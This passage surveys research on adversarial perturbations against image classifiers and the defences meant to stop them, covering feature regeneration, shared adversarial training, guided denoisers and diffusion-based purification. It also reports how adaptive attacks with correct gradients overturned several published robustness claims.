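Selective feature regeneration leaves the image alone and repairs the classifier's internal features. Borkar and colleagues start from a limit on how much a perturbation r can change a filter's output:

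‖eₘ‖∞ ≤ ‖Wₘ‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

Here eₘ is the change in the output of filter m, and ‖Wₘ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With ξ = 10, the output of a filter with ‖Wₘ‖₁ = 3 can change by up to 30 at any position, while that of a filter with ‖Wₘ‖₁ = 0.2 can change by at most 2. The weights alone therefore show which filters are most exposed.

To check this ranking, they removed the disturbance from the most exposed half of CaffeNet's first-layer filters. Accuracy on 1,000 perturbed images rose from 10% to 56%, close to the 58% on clean images. An actual defence doesn't have the clean features, so it has to learn to estimate them.

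In each protected layer, a small unit of four convolutions repairs the outputs of the most vulnerable half of the filters, while the other half pass through unchanged. The defence uses no detector and protects at most six layers. Training adjusts only the units, using the ordinary classification loss on clean and perturbed images.

The 2,000 training patterns are mixtures of 25 real ones. The program repeatedly replaces the current mixture with α times a random real pattern plus 1 − α times the mixture, where α is a random number between 0 and 1. Such a weighted average can never exceed the L∞ limit. The program stops when the mixture is longer than the shortest real pattern. Averaging nearly perpendicular patterns produces a shorter one, so a mixture is usually long enough only if one real pattern dominates it.

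The defence kept a restoration of at least 0.84 against six algorithms it had not been trained on. For white-box attacks, Borkar and colleagues retrained it on patterns computed against the defence itself. The attacker then reached a fooling ratio of only 0.42 on CaffeNet, even after 600 passes through the data, though a pattern that changes 42% of predictions is still a serious attack. The ratio against PRN was 0.87, but PRN had no such retraining, which may explain as much of the difference as the repair of internal features does.

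A second white-box test, on a ResNet-152, used a form of PGD that updates one shared pattern over random batches of images. Accuracy was 73.1% with the defence and 27.0% without it, compared with 79% on clean images. This attack may have been weak. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, but this attack left 68.9% accuracy on a guided denoiser, a different cleaning network, while patterns that the standard algorithm computed without knowledge of that denoiser left roughly 40%.

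### Shared adversarial training

A defender can also train the classifier itself to resist universal patterns. Ordinary adversarial training already helps, because an attacker who may choose a different perturbation for each image can always choose the same one for all of them. The worst universal perturbation therefore does no more damage than the worst individual ones:

loss on clean images ≤ loss under a universal perturbation ≤ loss under individual perturbations

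Ordinary adversarial training minimises the largest of these three losses, which lowers clean accuracy more than defending against universal patterns requires. Computing a new universal pattern at every training step would be too slow. Mummadi and colleagues compromise by dividing each batch into groups and computing one perturbation per group. A batch of 128 images split into groups of 64 needs two perturbations, each of which has to work on 64 images. This takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training.

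An attack on a whole group of images can make the loss on a few of them very high while the rest are still classified correctly. The program therefore caps each image's loss at −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, so lowering the probability of the correct class below 0.2 does not increase the loss further.

Mummadi and colleagues measured the smallest ξ at which a universal pattern, computed with full access to the network, made it misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, this threshold was 14.9 for an ordinary network with 93.25% clean accuracy. Shared adversarial training raised it to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, or to 44.1 if clean accuracy could fall to 90%. On 200 classes of ImageNet, the threshold rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while clean accuracy fell from 77.57% to 72.74%. Smaller patterns also cause errors, though fewer, so these thresholds are not safe limits.

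Ordinary adversarial training did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10, trailing shared adversarial training by only about 5 units of ξ at the same clean accuracy. It is also much better against attacks on individual images. In a test on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel, an attacker who wanted to impose a chosen false scene needed a perturbation of 11 per image after ordinary training but only 5.9 after shared training. With a universal pattern, the same attack required 62.5 after ordinary training and 111.7 after shared training.

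Mummadi and colleagues suggest an explanation for this trade-off. A perturbation made for one image can both add false edges and erase the image's own, but a universal perturbation can only add structure because the attacker computes it without knowing the image. Training on universal perturbations therefore teaches the network to ignore added structure but not to cope with missing edges.

In the second white-box test, Borkar and colleagues compare their method's 73.1% accuracy with 72.7% for shared adversarial training. They took the 72.7% figure from Mummadi and colleagues, whose ImageNet experiments used a different network and only 200 classes. It also matches the 72.74% accuracy on clean images, so it may not be an accuracy under attack.

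### Universal patterns for vision-language models

Universal perturbations now also target models that process images and text together. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that adds a fixed pattern to every image and swaps a word in every text for a fixed replacement. The attacker computes both on a substitute model, without access to the target model, its data or its task. *LAMP* (2026) describes a universal perturbation against models that answer questions about several images at once. The attack still succeeded 70.23% of the time against one of the defences tested.

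In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu (2026) sorts defences into three groups: adversarial fine-tuning, updating the model's weights as inputs arrive, and altering the inputs or their internal representations without training. PRN resembles the third group, but it needs training, with class labels as targets. Many vision-language models have no fixed list of classes, so a rectifier would need another target. One option is to make the model's internal features for the cleaned image match those for the unperturbed original, as guided denoisers do.

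### Guided denoisers

A denoiser that removes perturbations made for individual images has a harder task, because it never receives the same pattern twice. The obvious training loss compares the cleaned image with the original pixel by pixel. However, small remaining errors can still change the classifier's output. The high-level representation guided denoiser compares the classifier's responses instead:

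loss = ‖f(D(x′)) − f(x)‖₁

Here x′ is the attacked image, x is the clean one, D is the denoiser, and f is the output of a late layer of the classifier. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) lists three variants. One uses the last convolutional layer, another uses the logits, and the third replaces the comparison with the classification loss. The third has nearly the same objective as PRN.

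The guided denoiser won first place in the defence competition at NIPS 2017. *CAAD 2018* (2018) regards this as evidence that it resists transfer attacks. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini then ran standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen class every time. They didn't need a new technique because the denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients.

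The same paper reduced the accuracy of Pixel Deflection to 0%. That defence replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image. It had outperformed PRN against all six unseen attack algorithms in Borkar and colleagues' tests, so success against perturbations computed without accounting for a defence is poor evidence that the defence will resist an adaptive attack.

PRN would probably do no better than the guided denoiser against perturbations made for individual images, because both place a differentiable network before a fixed classifier. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can also use the universal pattern that fooled PRN and CaffeNet 87% of the time, so individual attacks would succeed at least as often.

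### Cleaning with generative models

A cleaner that learns what ordinary images look like does not depend on a particular attack and can be used with any existing classifier. Defense-GAN, from 2018, uses the generator of a generative adversarial network. For each input, it searches for the closest image that the generator can produce and passes that image to the classifier. A perturbation should disappear because the generator has never learned to produce it.

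Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) report in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that defences that clean images with a generative model had usually done worse than adversarial training, particularly against adaptive attacks. They suggest mode collapse as one likely reason. A generator with this fault produces only part of the variety in its training data, so it may be unable to closely match even a clean photograph.

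Nie and colleagues replaced the generator with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds noise to the image:

noisy image = √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

With α = 0.9 and pixel values from −1 to 1, the added noise has a typical size of about 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, far larger than a perturbation of 8 levels. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the result. The noise must be large enough to mask the perturbation without erasing the object in the picture.

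Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, but this does not prove that DiffPure restores an individual image. Their upper bound on the distance between the purified and clean images is the full length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise.

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Nie and colleagues reported that it beat the best adversarial training of the time by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet.

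### Getting gradients through a diffusion model

Storing every purification step for backpropagation takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this method's numerical errors weakened the attack. They instead computed gradients through a version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They then ran the finished adversarial examples through the real purifier.

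Lee and Kim ran 200 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and averaged 20 random purifications at every step. DiffPure kept 46.84% accuracy, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used adjoint gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, which steers the purification towards the input image, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. That of DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

Two standard attacks overestimated DiffPure's robustness. AutoAttack left it with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD. BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, left it with 81.45%. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA's approximation is reasonable for JPEG compression and simple filters, which hardly change clean images, but diffusion models change even clean images considerably, so the approximate gradient no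 longer matches the real one.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the programs researchers had used to attack diffusion purifiers. Some averaged too few random purifications. In others, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Attacks on guided purifiers left out the gradient through the guidance.

The last error was especially serious for MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so all the attacker's information about the input has to pass through the missing gradient. Its developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the attack used correct gradients, robust accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

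### How many attempts the attacker gets

DiffPure adds fresh noise each time it purifies an image, so the same image can be classified correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Early tests purified each finished adversarial example once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly. A perturbation that works on 10% of purifications has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

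Kassis and colleagues therefore measured the share of images that DiffPure classified correctly in all ten purifications. They also tested a majority vote, in which the system purifies each image ten times and returns the most common label. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the classifiers and numbers of test images differ.

| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | 70.64% |
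| Lee and Kim, PGD with averaging | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, correct in all ten | 17.19% |

The last figure applies if an attacker needs only one success in ten attempts, as someone trying to get past a spam filter might. The majority-vote figure better reflects what a careful defender could achieve, but it is still far below the roughly 75% that the best adversarially trained networks reach on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with majority voting kept 29.69% or 32.81%, depending on the classifier, compared with 71.0% for the best adversarially trained model in earlier comparisons.

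The remaining protection seems to come largely from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws in advance and concluded that the purifiers mostly make an effective attack direction hard to find and have little ability to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purification rarely restores the response to the clean image and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation.

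Kassis and colleagues also explain why diffusion models don't simply pull attacked images back towards realistic ones. The diffusion model is a neural network, and an attacker can exploit its errors. An attack with accurate gradients finds inputs that the model turns into images the classifier mislabels. In their experiments, techniques designed for attacking diffusion purifiers gave no consistent advantage over ordinary attacks with correct gradients.

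### Smooth perturbations

An attack that changes neighbouring pixels independently produces fine-grained patterns, which DiffPure's noise easily masks. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that passes its changes through small adjustable filters, so that neighbouring pixels change together. It limits perceptual distance, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person, instead of L∞ distance.

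This attack left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 0% on ImageNet. Resistance to small independent pixel changes therefore does not necessarily extend to smooth ones. These figures don't show that purification is worse than adversarial training, because the attack also reduced an adversarially trained classifier, apparently placed behind DiffPure, to 0.78% accuracy.

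The adaptive attack on web-shop agents in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) also includes a low-frequency perturbation. For each page, the attacker makes one low-frequency perturbation and one directly on the pixels, and the defence fails if either succeeds. The attack averages over only two noise draws per step, so the added-noise defence's 12.1% accuracy under attack may still overestimate its robustness.

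### Purifiers that optimise the image

Some newer purifiers keep adjusting the image until a diffusion model rates it as more natural. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine the model's estimates at several noise levels. A high noise level removes more of the perturbation but also more detail, and a low one keeps more of both. With two levels, the target for each pixel is

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

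If the coarse estimate is 0.40, the fine estimate is 0.50 and γ is 1.5, the target is 0.55. The purifier moves the image towards the target, computes new estimates and repeats.

On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, TARO reached 88.57% accuracy under PGD with averaging, while DiffPure reached 51.25%. That attack used a one-step approximation to the purifier's gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimisation, the two-level version's accuracy fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. A variant that also uses a trained model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.50% accuracy, measured on 128 images.

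If the 87.50% is right, this variant is more than 12 points better than the best adversarially trained networks, but Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with averaging on DiffPure, so the true figure could be lower. In a small test, the same variant kept 90.10% accuracy under the smooth-perturbation attack that reduced DiffPure to 0%. Either TARO removes smooth perturbations unusually well, or that attack also needs adapting to its optimisation loop. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks without correct gradients through such loops can severely overestimate robustness, as happened with DiffPure and MimicDiffusion.
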